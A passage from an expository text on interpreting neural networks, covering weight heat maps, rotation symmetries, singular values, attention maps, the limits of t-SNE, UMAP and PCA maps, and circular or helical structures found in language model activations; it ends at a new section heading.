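The shuffled matrix no longer has a diagonal band, but it still does the same blurring if we list the inputs in the order 5, 2, 6, 4, 1, 3 and the outputs in the order 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 4. For instance, its top row adds pixels 2, 3 and 4 to give output 3.

The neurons in the middle of a network, unlike pixels, usually have no natural order. If we swap two of them, along with their rows in the matrix before them and their columns in the matrix after them, the network's outputs stay the same. A heat map that looks like noise is therefore weak evidence that a matrix has no simple structure. A program can search for an order that puts similar rows together, but sorting can also create a pattern. If we sort the rows of a random matrix by their totals, the heat map will tend to shade from light to dark.

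Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers on the same mathematical task from different random starting points. Pairs of models agreed on 99.2 per cent of test cases on average. But when Konda blended the weights of two models in various proportions, the worst blend was right only 44 per cent of the time on average. Konda expected such failures because equivalent networks can store their neurons in different orders. He didn't try to line up the neurons before blending, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the models came from neuron order alone.

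### Inserting a rotation

Changing the axes between two matrices can alter their heat maps even more than shuffling. Suppose matrix A has rows (5, 0) and (0, 10), and matrix B has rows (10, 0) and (0, 15). A turns the input (1, 1) into (5, 10), and B then turns (5, 10) into (50, 150).

Now we insert a rotation after A and the inverse rotation before B, so that the two cancel. We use a rotation of about 53 degrees, whose matrix has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). We can then absorb the rotation into A and its inverse into B.

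| | Original rows | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0), (0, 10) | (3, −8), (4, 6) |
| B | (10, 0), (0, 15) | (6, 8), (−12, 9) |

The new A sends (1, 1) to (−5, 10), and the new B sends that to (50, 150), the same output as before. The new pair matches the original pair on every input, even though each matrix in the original heat maps handles the two coordinates separately and each matrix in the new ones mixes them.

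This works because nothing happens between the two matrices. Many neural networks add a nonlinear step there that replaces negative numbers with zero. That step would leave the original middle vector, (5, 10), unchanged, but it would turn (−5, 10) into (0, 10), which would change the final output from (50, 150) to (80, 90).

### Where a transformer favours particular axes

Rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together leaves every score unchanged, because a shared rotation doesn't alter dot products (Singh, 2026, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*). The value and output matrices can also be rotated together without changing the head's output, since only a weighted average over tokens comes between them.

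In PyTorch's picture of the GPT-2 head, many coordinates of the queries and keys hardly changed from token to token, and PyTorch suggested that a smallish subset might carry the useful signal. A rotation would mix the steady coordinates with the varying ones, so almost all of them would vary, while the attention weights stayed the same. The queries would still vary in the same number of directions, but it would no longer look as if only particular coordinates mattered.

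A rotation can even run through a whole model. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running activation vector, and many models rescale that vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change this number. *ARO* (2026) explains that the model's outputs stay exactly the same if one shared rotation applies to every matrix that takes in the running vector or adds to it. (We first have to move any learned scaling of individual coordinates into the next matrix.)

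In other parts of a transformer, the choice of axes does matter. The feed-forward part of each layer has a nonlinear step that acts on each number separately, so in general we can reorder its neurons without changing the output, but not rotate them. Many models also use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. With standard settings and 128 coordinates per head, the first pair rotates by about 57 degrees per token and the last by less than a hundredth of a degree. We can still apply a further rotation within a pair without changing the attention scores, but mixing a fast pair with a slow one would change them.

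Training can favour particular axes even where the outputs don't depend on them. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, whichever axes we use to describe it. Adam, a common training method, also divides each coordinate's change by the recent size of its slope, which makes all the changes equally large on the first step. If the slopes along two axes are 3 and 4, gradient descent changes the two coordinates in the ratio 3 to 4, while Adam first changes them equally, in a direction about 8 degrees away. If we turned the axes so that the entire slope lay along one of them, both methods would move in the same direction.

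To test this in a real network, Singh trained pairs of small transformers whose query and key matrices differed only by rotations. Each pair started with identical outputs and saw the same data. Under gradient descent, the two transformers stayed together to within rounding error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. In principle, the rotation makes no difference under Muon, a newer training method.

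How much this matters depends on the network. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights did significantly worse when Adam worked on rotated weights. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotation made little difference to ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. So individual coordinates can be worth looking at, but someone has to show this for the part of the model in the picture. Even Adam ignores the order of the coordinates, so the arrangement of cells in a heat map can still be arbitrary.

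### Singular values

If we draw a circle on the sheet instead of squares, we can summarise a matrix without depending on the axes. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse. The longest and shortest distances from the ellipse's centre to its edge are the singular values of the matrix, and the directions in which we measure them are singular vectors.

For a 2 × 2 matrix, the squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, and the product of the singular values is the factor by which the matrix scales areas. Here the squares add up to 4 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 14 and the product is 6, so the singular values are about 3.26 and 1.84.

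Rotations and shuffling don't affect singular values. Matrix A has singular values of 10 and 5 both before and after the rotation, and both versions of the blurring matrix have 2.80, 2.25, 1.45, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.25. Larger matrices also have one singular value for each axis of a higher-dimensional ellipsoid, which a computer can find easily even though nobody can draw it. (PCA makes the same calculation for a table of data after subtracting the average.)

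Singular values leave out a lot about a matrix. For example, a quarter turn and a matrix that does nothing both have singular values of 1 and 1. The singular values of one matrix from a pair can also be misleading. If we double all the query weights in an attention head and halve all the key weights, the scores stay the same, but the singular values of the query matrix double. For such pairs, it is safer to calculate the singular values of the two matrices' product.

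Singular vectors can make a better heat map, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) showed in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They compared language models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Each cell in their heat map shows the cosine between a singular vector of the original matrix and one of the fine-tuned matrix. Rotating the axes doesn't change these cosines, and the singular values put the vectors in a meaningful order.

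When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, the grid had a clear diagonal, so the main directions had barely changed. With LoRA, a cheaper method that adds the product of two thin matrices, some columns were almost blank, because those directions resembled none of the original ones. (They can still be mixtures of the originals, just as the long diagonal of a high-dimensional cube is nearly orthogonal to each of the edges that add up to it.)

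Shuttleworth and colleagues suspected that these new directions made the models forget some of their earlier training. To test this, they took one model trained on mathematics and shrank the largest new direction in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on mathematics fell by 0.1 per cent. Shrinking original directions with similar singular values made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the blank columns showed something real about what the matrices did.

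### Overwriting the stripes

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, started from heat maps of queries and keys. In the language model Llama-2-7B, a few coordinates were far larger than the rest, and they were at similar positions in different heads, which made stripes across the picture. The stripes appeared in the tested models with RoPE but not in those without it, such as GPT-2. They lay among the pairs of coordinates that RoPE rotates slowly, so the choice of axes wasn't arbitrary.

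The researchers claimed that the large values help models use information in the prompt more than they help them recall facts learned in training. To test this, they replaced the largest values in the queries and keys with an average while the model processed the prompt. These are the results for Llama3-8B, in per cent correct.

| Task | Unchanged | Largest values replaced | Smallest values replaced |
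|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
| Finding a short number hidden in text | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |

The large values clearly matter, and performance fell most on tasks that depend on the prompt. In another test, the prompt contained false geography, such as a claim that New York had moved to the United Kingdom. Unchanged models answered correctly about half the time, and the altered models did better, presumably because the false claim influenced them less.

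But the comparison with the smallest values is weak, because replacing a tiny number with an average changes a vector much less than removing its largest number. A fairer comparison would make an equally large change elsewhere. On the film reviews, guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 11 per cent suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its text also became much more repetitive. Jin and colleagues' experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the stripes matter than to the claim about what they are for.

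### Attention maps as explanations

Attention grids avoid some of the problems with weight heat maps, because their rows and columns are tokens in the order of the text, and rotating the queries and keys leaves them unchanged. In 2019, researchers argued about whether a bright cell shows which word the model relied on. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing high-weight tokens often had little effect, while removing low-weight tokens sometimes caused serious failures. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results didn't fully rule out attention as an explanation.

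A weight can mislead because the head multiplies it by a value vector, which the grid doesn't show. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of (0.1, 0) contributes (0.09, 0), while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of (5, 0) contributes (0.5, 0), over five times as much. The bright column for the first token in the GPT-2 head can also mislead, because models often give the first few tokens a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

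More recent studies test attention pictures by intervening in the model. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent. This had no effect on two models, may have harmed a third, and had mixed effects on a fourth that roughly cancelled out. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five places apart but looked for benefits at much longer distances, and they changed every head in the same way. The result is evidence against the simple rule that more attention means more influence, but a particular head could still matter.

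A picture of a model's attention can show what kind of input matters without reliably showing which inputs matter most. Konda's small transformers classified mathematical curves using 128 numbers per curve, of which those at prime positions determine the rest. Of the 200 attention heads in the first layers of the 50 models, 198 gave more attention to prime positions. In one representative model, positions 11 and 13 received the most. Konda then replaced the activations at one position with those from a curve of the other class and measured how far the output moved. Position 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention in the head that Konda compared, and position 11 wasn't in the top ten.

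Researchers have also used attention pictures to find components that affect a model's accuracy. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They found attention heads that focused on a few earlier sentences, often ones that set out a plan or reconsidered a previous step. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. But the attention a sentence received from them was only weakly correlated (0.22) with how much replacing that sentence changed what followed, so the pictures were more useful for choosing which heads to test than for identifying important sentences.

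## What do flat maps of high-dimensional data preserve?

People who work with high-dimensional data often draw it as a flat map, with one dot for each item and similar items close together. The items might be cells, news articles or the activation vectors of a neural network. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP are three popular methods for making these maps. Each preserves different properties of the data, and no method can preserve them all.

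### Not enough room on a plane

In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. In n dimensions, n + 1 points can. Four points in a plane come closest to this when they form a square, whose diagonals are 41 per cent longer than its sides. The distortion grows with the number of points. If a thousand points are all 1 unit apart and we draw them on a flat map with no two dots closer than that, the two dots farthest from each other will be more than 30 units apart. Real data can come close to this case, because distances in high dimensions tend to be similar.

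Clusters also run out of room on a flat map. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) generated 5,000 points in ten dimensions, grouped into ten clusters that were all equally far apart. Their method draws each cluster separately, then moves the drawings into position without stretching them. The clusters ended up in a ring with a radius of 4.40, and each was about 7.32 wide. The ring's circumference is about 27.6, which leaves room for roughly four clusters side by side, so the ten overlapped. Specialists call this the crowding problem. Coda and colleagues removed almost all the overlap by aiming for twice the true distances between clusters, but then the gaps no longer had their true size.

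A flat map can't always keep each point's neighbours closer to it than other points are, even if we let the distances change. In ten dimensions, for example, we can put one point at the origin and 20 others 1 unit away from it, in both directions along each axis. Each of the 20 is then closer to the origin than to any of the other 19, which are at least 1.41 units away. A flat map can't preserve this, because at most five dots in a plane can all be closer to a central dot than they are to one another.

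Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved a general version of this in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. For almost all possible patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points farther away grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of n. The growth is only slightly slower if each point has just a few neighbours, and clear clusters don't remove the problem. With enough points, any flat map of such data will misplace some neighbours. But the theorem is about typical patterns among all the possible ones, and real data may be easier to map. For instance, points along a path or around a loop fit in a plane without errors.

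### How PCA makes a map

A PCA map is a projection onto the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. A point's positions along these directions are its coordinates on the map. No other flat projection keeps more of the variance. The user mainly chooses how to scale the measurements and which pair of directions to draw.

Distances on a PCA map can be too short but never too long, because a projection can't increase the distance between two points. The earlier example of effective dimension used six points, (±2, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). A map of the first two coordinates keeps 83 per cent of their variance, but it puts (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), which are 2 units apart, on the same spot. So items far apart on a PCA map are at least that far apart in the original data, but two dots that touch may represent very different items.

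The share of the variance that a map keeps gives some idea of how much is missing. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers, and the first two directions held 6.6 per cent of the variance. For 23,800 mouse brain cells, whose data they had already reduced to 50 dimensions, the first two directions held 49.1 per cent.

### How t-SNE and UMAP make a map

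t-SNE doesn't project the data. It places the dots wherever they best reproduce a list of neighbours:

1. For each point, it gives every other point a share that falls with distance along a bell curve. A point at distance d gets a share proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the curve, and the shares add up to 1.
2. It adjusts σ separately for each point until the shares match a perplexity chosen by the user, which here is roughly the number of neighbours.
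3. It combines the two shares for each pair of points into one number, p, scaled so that the numbers for all pairs add up to 1.
4. It gives each pair of dots on the map a matching number, q, proportional to 1/(1 + m²), where m is their distance on the map.
5. Starting from some initial layout, it moves the dots step by step to reduce the sum of p × log(p/q) over all pairs.

For example, suppose three points lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from another point, and σ is 1. Their shares are about 81, 18 and 1 per cent, and the perplexity is 1.7. A higher perplexity would widen the curve and give the farther points more weight.

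The sum in step 5 is large when true neighbours are far apart on the map, but it grows much less when distant points are placed close together. The steps also explain why cluster sizes and gaps mean so little. If we made one cluster ten times as wide, σ would become ten times as large for its points, and their shares within the cluster would stay the same. The map stretches gaps because the bell curve falls to a hundredth of its peak at about 3 times σ, while 1/(1 + m²) doesn't fall that far until m is about 10. This stretching is deliberate, because it relieves the crowding problem.

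UMAP starts by linking each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and giving each link a strength p between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, two dots at distance m on the map have a strength of f = 1/(1 + m²). UMAP then arranges the dots to make the sum of −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f) over all pairs as small as it can. Two perfect neighbours (p = 1) that end up 3 units apart have f = 0.1 and add 2.3 to the sum. Two unlinked points (p = 0) that end up a third of a unit apart have f = 0.9 and also add 2.3. So neighbours attract and unlinked points repel, but as Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) point out in *EmbedOR*, UMAP repels all unlinked points by the same rule, so it treats a point that just missed the list of neighbours the same as one on the far side of the data.

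Raising the number of neighbours in UMAP makes it consider a wider region around each point. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly the dots can pack. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP uses stronger attraction than t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact. Both methods can produce different maps from different starting layouts.

| On the map | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
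| Two dots are far apart | The items are at least that far apart | They are probably not near neighbours, but the distance means little |
| Two dots touch | The items may differ in directions not shown | They are often similar, but this needs checking |
| One cluster is wider than another | It varies more in the directions shown | This may say nothing about the data |
| There is a wide gap between clusters | The gap in the data is at least as wide | There may be two groups, but the width of the gap means little |
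| A dot lies further to the right | It is further along a direction in the data | This means nothing, because turning the map changes nothing |

### How many neighbours survive

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE kept the most of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to match all distances at once, best preserved the overall pattern of distances.

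But even the maps that keep the most neighbours may not keep many. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, made seven maps of each of several large datasets and counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the map. After a correction for chance, the best maps kept 46 per cent for images of tissue, 31 per cent for a million passages of text, and 12 per cent for both brain cells and grocery shoppers. Han's own variant of t-SNE made the best map in each case, so ordinary t-SNE kept fewer. On the map of brain cells, most of the ten dots nearest to any given dot will not be its nearest neighbours in the original data, though many may be cells of the same type.

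Han also tested the common claim that t-SNE preserves neighbours better and PCA preserves the overall layout better. The claim held on seven of twelve large datasets. On the shopper data, t-SNE was better at both. For the million passages, t-SNE was more faithful for neighbourhoods of up to about 150,000 passages (margin of error 79,000 to 222,000), and PCA was more faithful for larger ones. Raising t-SNE's perplexity improved the overall layout of a map of handwritten digits but preserved fewer neighbours.

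### The same map from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map can't show how strong the clusters in the data are. The proof relies on a property of step 1. Adding the same amount to every squared distance shrinks every value on the bell curve by the same factor, which cancels when the shares are scaled to add up to 1. In the example with distances 1, 2 and 3, the squared distances are 1, 4 and 9. Adding 100 to each square changes the distances to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The three points are now almost equally far away, but their shares are still 81, 18 and 1 per cent.

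With enough dimensions, we can construct data like this by adding a new axis for each point and moving the point √50 units along it. Any two points then differ by √50 along two of the new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

The silhouette score is a standard measure of how strongly data cluster. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is b − a divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. If every distance within a cluster is 1 and every distance between clusters is 3, the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances lowers it to 0.04, but t-SNE treats the two datasets as identical.

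The general theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points. For any fraction, however small, there is an impostor dataset with that fraction of the original's silhouette score and exactly the same possible final t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a well-known dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The two maps are hard to tell apart, but a heat map of the distances between cells shows that the impostor's clusters are much weaker.

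The impostor dataset keeps every distance in the same order, so each cell's nearest neighbour stays the same. The theorem therefore shows that the map can't be trusted about how strong the clusters are, but it doesn't show that t-SNE invented them. A second, more worrying theorem shows that any map t-SNE can produce can also come from data whose distances are as close to equal as we like. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally distant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent, and got very different maps. But they chose the changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often chance alone would produce a misleading map.

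UMAP did little better in their experiments, which they describe as preliminary. It produced similar clusters for the real and impostor cells, although in different places. Its maps of nearly equidistant points were also very unstable.

### One added point

Adding a single point can also hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one more point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, but the PCA map still showed them.

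In three dimensions, a point in the gap between two clusters probably wouldn't matter much. In 2,000 dimensions, the added average point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, as long as the two clusters' centres are fairly close together. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 within a cluster, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about 4,000, but the squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre is only about 2,000. No flat map can put the average next to all 400 points while keeping them apart from one another. A lower perplexity makes the problem worse because it gives the nearest neighbour a larger share.

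A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could considerably change the shape of its clusters. Data with many points near the average may be rare, and these examples were designed to disrupt the maps. Still, they show that a t-SNE map without clusters is weak evidence that the data have none.

Outliers cause the opposite problem: they lie far from everything else in the data, but t-SNE draws them much closer to the other points. This makes it a poor tool for finding them. An outlier's shares in step 1 still add up to 1, so t-SNE pulls it towards its nearest neighbours like any other point. Bergam and colleagues proved that, with many points, the gap between an outlier and the rest of a t-SNE map can't be more than about 3.27 times the width of the rest (or 3.27 units, if the rest is less than 1 unit wide). In practice, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample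 of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

### Breaks in continuous paths

Some data, such as measurements of cells at successive stages of development, form a continuous path. Saidi and colleagues tested several methods on noisy artificial data shaped like circles, a rolled-up sheet, rings and a branching tree. UMAP broke continuous parts into pieces in every dataset. Both UMAP and t-SNE also broke up the path formed by 25,000 developing stem cells, with UMAP's breaks mostly at the later stages.

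Saidi and colleagues identified the breaks with their own measure of distance, which is also the basis of EmbedOR, the mapping method they propose. A more independent test is how well distances on the map match differences in the cells' age. The correlation was 0.65 for EmbedOR, 0.63 for t-SNE and 0.61 for UMAP, using the best of many settings for t-SNE and UMAP. So the breaks can mislead anyone reading the map by eye, but the t-SNE and UMAP maps still contained nearly as much information about the cells' age as the EmbedOR map.

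De Bodt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue. UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters, while other methods showed continuous development. They warn that in a map of human genotypes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A reader could easily conclude from this that human populations are more separate than they are.

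### What the maps are good for

De Bodt and colleagues defend these maps as a way to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data. Their own maps have revealed a common precursor of two cell types and groups of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. A map can also reveal unexpected duplicate samples or wrong labels. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, multidimensional scaling produced a blur because the distances were too similar to reproduce in a plane. t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters of paragraphs on recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

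This suggests that ignoring an amount shared by all the squared distances is often useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, as the extra axes did for the impostor, and t-SNE removes it. The result reveals the clusters if that shared amount is noise, and "exaggerates" them otherwise. Readers can't tell which from the map alone, but someone who knows how the data were collected may be able to.

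t-SNE also has a guarantee, which Saidi and colleagues explain: a certain version of it will draw clusters as separate groups if the distances within each cluster are all similar and the distances between clusters are much larger. However, separate groups on a map don't prove that the data had well-separated clusters. The guarantee also doesn't cover long or curved clusters, and the popular software differs from the version in the proof.

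The defence depends on people using the maps as intended. De Bodt and colleagues cite studies in which people tended to ignore what a method optimises and preferred eye-catching maps. How eye-catching a map was depended partly on how well it separated the classes. People may therefore choose the maps that exaggerate clusters most.

### Checking a map

An easy check is to remake the map with different random starting positions, settings and samples of the data. Groups that appear only once are probably not worth pursuing. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports that UMAP's layouts changed much more than t-SNE's between resamples, although the two had similar average scores for trustworthiness, which measures the extent to which a point's neighbours on the map are also its neighbours in the data. A good average score therefore doesn't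 guarantee a stable layout. Remaking the map can't reveal an impostor dataset, because its maps match the original's at every perplexity. To detect one, we need the high-dimensional distances. If the average distance is 10.05 within clusters and 10.44 between them, the clusters are weak, however clear they look on the map.

Comparing lists of neighbours is more direct. We can pick a dot, list its ten nearest neighbours on the map and in the original space, and count how many appear on both lists. Han's measure averages this count over all dots, then corrects for chance.

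If expected groups are missing from a map, the cause may be the data or the layout. To find out which, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, suggest checking the links between neighbours before the method draws anything. For example, if a cell has equally strong links to ten others and only five are of its own type, the links already mix the types, so no layout based on them is likely to separate the types well. If all ten are of its own type but the map scatters them, the layout is at fault. This check needs trusted labels. It should also count how many cells of the same type have no link, because very short lists of neighbours can look purer than they should.

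Distortion varies across a map, so it helps to mark where it is worst. *FADEx* (2026) colours a map by how much each neighbourhood has shrunk or expanded. In one example, the true neighbours of a badly distorted point were scattered across the map, while those of a well-placed point were still around it. Saidi and colleagues draw lines between points that are close by their own measure of distance. A bundle of long lines across a gap suggests that the method has separated points that belong close together. On a map of handwritten digits, such lines joined the 1s to the 4s and 7s. UMAP had placed the 1s far from these digits, even though people easily confuse them.

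### Looking at many projections in turn

A tour is an animated series of projections. The computer picks a plane through the data, projects the points onto it, then turns the plane a little and projects them again. As in a PCA map, distances in each frame may be too short but never too long. Two groups that overlap in one frame may separate in another, and a viewer can follow individual dots from frame to frame. A simpler alternative is to plot PCA's directions two at a time. In de Bodt and colleagues' genotype data, one population overlapped others on the first two directions but separated from them along the third.

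A tour works best in a modest number of dimensions. Suppose two clusters each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 units apart. A random plane in d dimensions shows, on average, 2/d of the squared distance between the centres. In ten dimensions, the centres typically look about 6 × √(2/10) = 2.7 units apart, so the clusters should be visible in many frames. In 768 dimensions, they look about 0.3 units apart, and a viewer could watch for hours without noticing two groups. PCA can first reduce the data to about ten dimensions, but then the tour can't show anything PCA removed.

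The computer can also search for planes that show clear groups. This is faster, but with many dimensions and few points, the search can find groups in pure noise, just as a perceptron with 14 weights can fit random answers to ten inputs. A good test is to project new data onto the same plane. If the groups were an accident of the first sample, they should disappear.

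## Are the shapes seen inside language models real?

Researchers who plot a language model's activation vectors have reported circles, helices, clusters and simplexes (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Such a shape is real in one sense if the vectors lie in it, and in a second sense if the model also uses it to produce its output. To show that the vectors lie in the shape, researchers need to establish that random vectors wouldn't give the same picture, that the shape also appears in new data, and that the plot doesn't leave out something important. To show that the model uses the shape, they have to change the vectors and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the shape.

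### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found several circles using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. The researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results using PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had similar circles for days and months.

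The search in GPT-2 covered 1,000 groups, and the circles usually appeared along the second and third PCA directions, not the first two. With that many plots, some will show shapes by chance. But seven random points, one for each day of the week, can go round their centre in 720 orders, and only two of these follow the calendar, one forwards and one backwards. The chance of getting calendar order is therefore one in 360 for the days, and about one in 20 million for the months. A month circle in calendar order is very unlikely to be a coincidence, even if several pairs of directions were tried.

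Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the vector for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions, so that only the position on the circle indicated a day. In the early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and found that the answer depended on the angle.

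This is good evidence that later layers can read the day from the circle. But a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic. GPT-2, for example, got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, while random guessing would average 7 and 12.

### Six plus August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle for the month named in a question but doesn't add months by moving around it, as it would if it added six by making a half turn. In layer 18, at the end of the question, the model combines that month with the number of months to add. The researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

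To see what layer 18 computes, researchers copied part of the activation vector from "What is six months after August?" into an ordinary addition question. The model then tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. Across many such tests, it gave the expected total over 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. When they copied from 6 + 8 into a question about months, it answered "February". The model apparently turns August into 8, adds 6 as it would to any number, and turns 14 into February.

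The totals themselves lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using only addition questions, and moving the vectors around the circles also changed the answers to calendar questions. But they had to push the vectors ten times as far from the centre as usual, which suggests that other parts of the vector matter too.

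These results are compatible with the earlier intervention, which showed that later layers can read a day from the circle but didn't show that they add by rotating it. Someone who had seen only a plot of the month circle could easily have guessed wrong about how the model adds.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through seven points makes the positions between the days look meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some evidence in Mistral that they are. The phrase "very early on Tuesday" moved the vector slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday.

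*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B by moving vectors along such a curve at a steady pace. Moving them in layer 2 hardly changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly between days. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. An experiment that intervenes only in a late layer can therefore make the ring look more continuous than it is.

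They also found shifts for time of day, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Then they gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the vector halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the vector the same distance outside the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite move made it 1.8 hours earlier.

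The arcs don't seem to represent uncertainty either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the vectors towards the centre of the ring rather than round it towards the other day.

The weekdays do lie in a circle, but the positions between them probably have no meaning in the model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to behave as separate points, because there are only seven of them, and that colours might behave differently. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the scores the model gives to the names of the days, but some of the pattern remains when they exclude those scores.

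### Counting characters

A quantity with many ordered values is a better candidate for a meaningful curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when a new line should start in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input is tokens without character counts.

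The researchers used a method related to sparse autoencoders and found ten features that responded to overlapping ranges of counts, which suggested that the model represented the counts along a curve. They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a shape like a helix in the first three.

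They then removed these directions from the activation vectors. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues used a text wrapped at 50 characters whose last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten more characters, so the model started a new line. They then subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for a different count. Making this change only within the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

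They also found that certain attention heads use the curve to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. These heads' query and key matrices turn the curve for one quantity so that it lines up with the curve for the other. Before this step, the cosine between vectors for a count and a width was at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count was almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width, so the head could detect that the line was nearly full. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

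This explanation helped the researchers find a way to disrupt the model. Some of these heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prompt without changing the line's length, it diverted the heads' attention and the model stopped predicting the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

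Predicting a quantity accurately from activation vectors shows that the vectors contain it, but not what shape it takes. A simple linear formula predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, and this easier test could have suggested, wrongly, that the counts lie along a straight line. Similarly, on a spiral staircase you can tell which step you are on from height alone, even though the stairs wind round.

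### Circles from word counts

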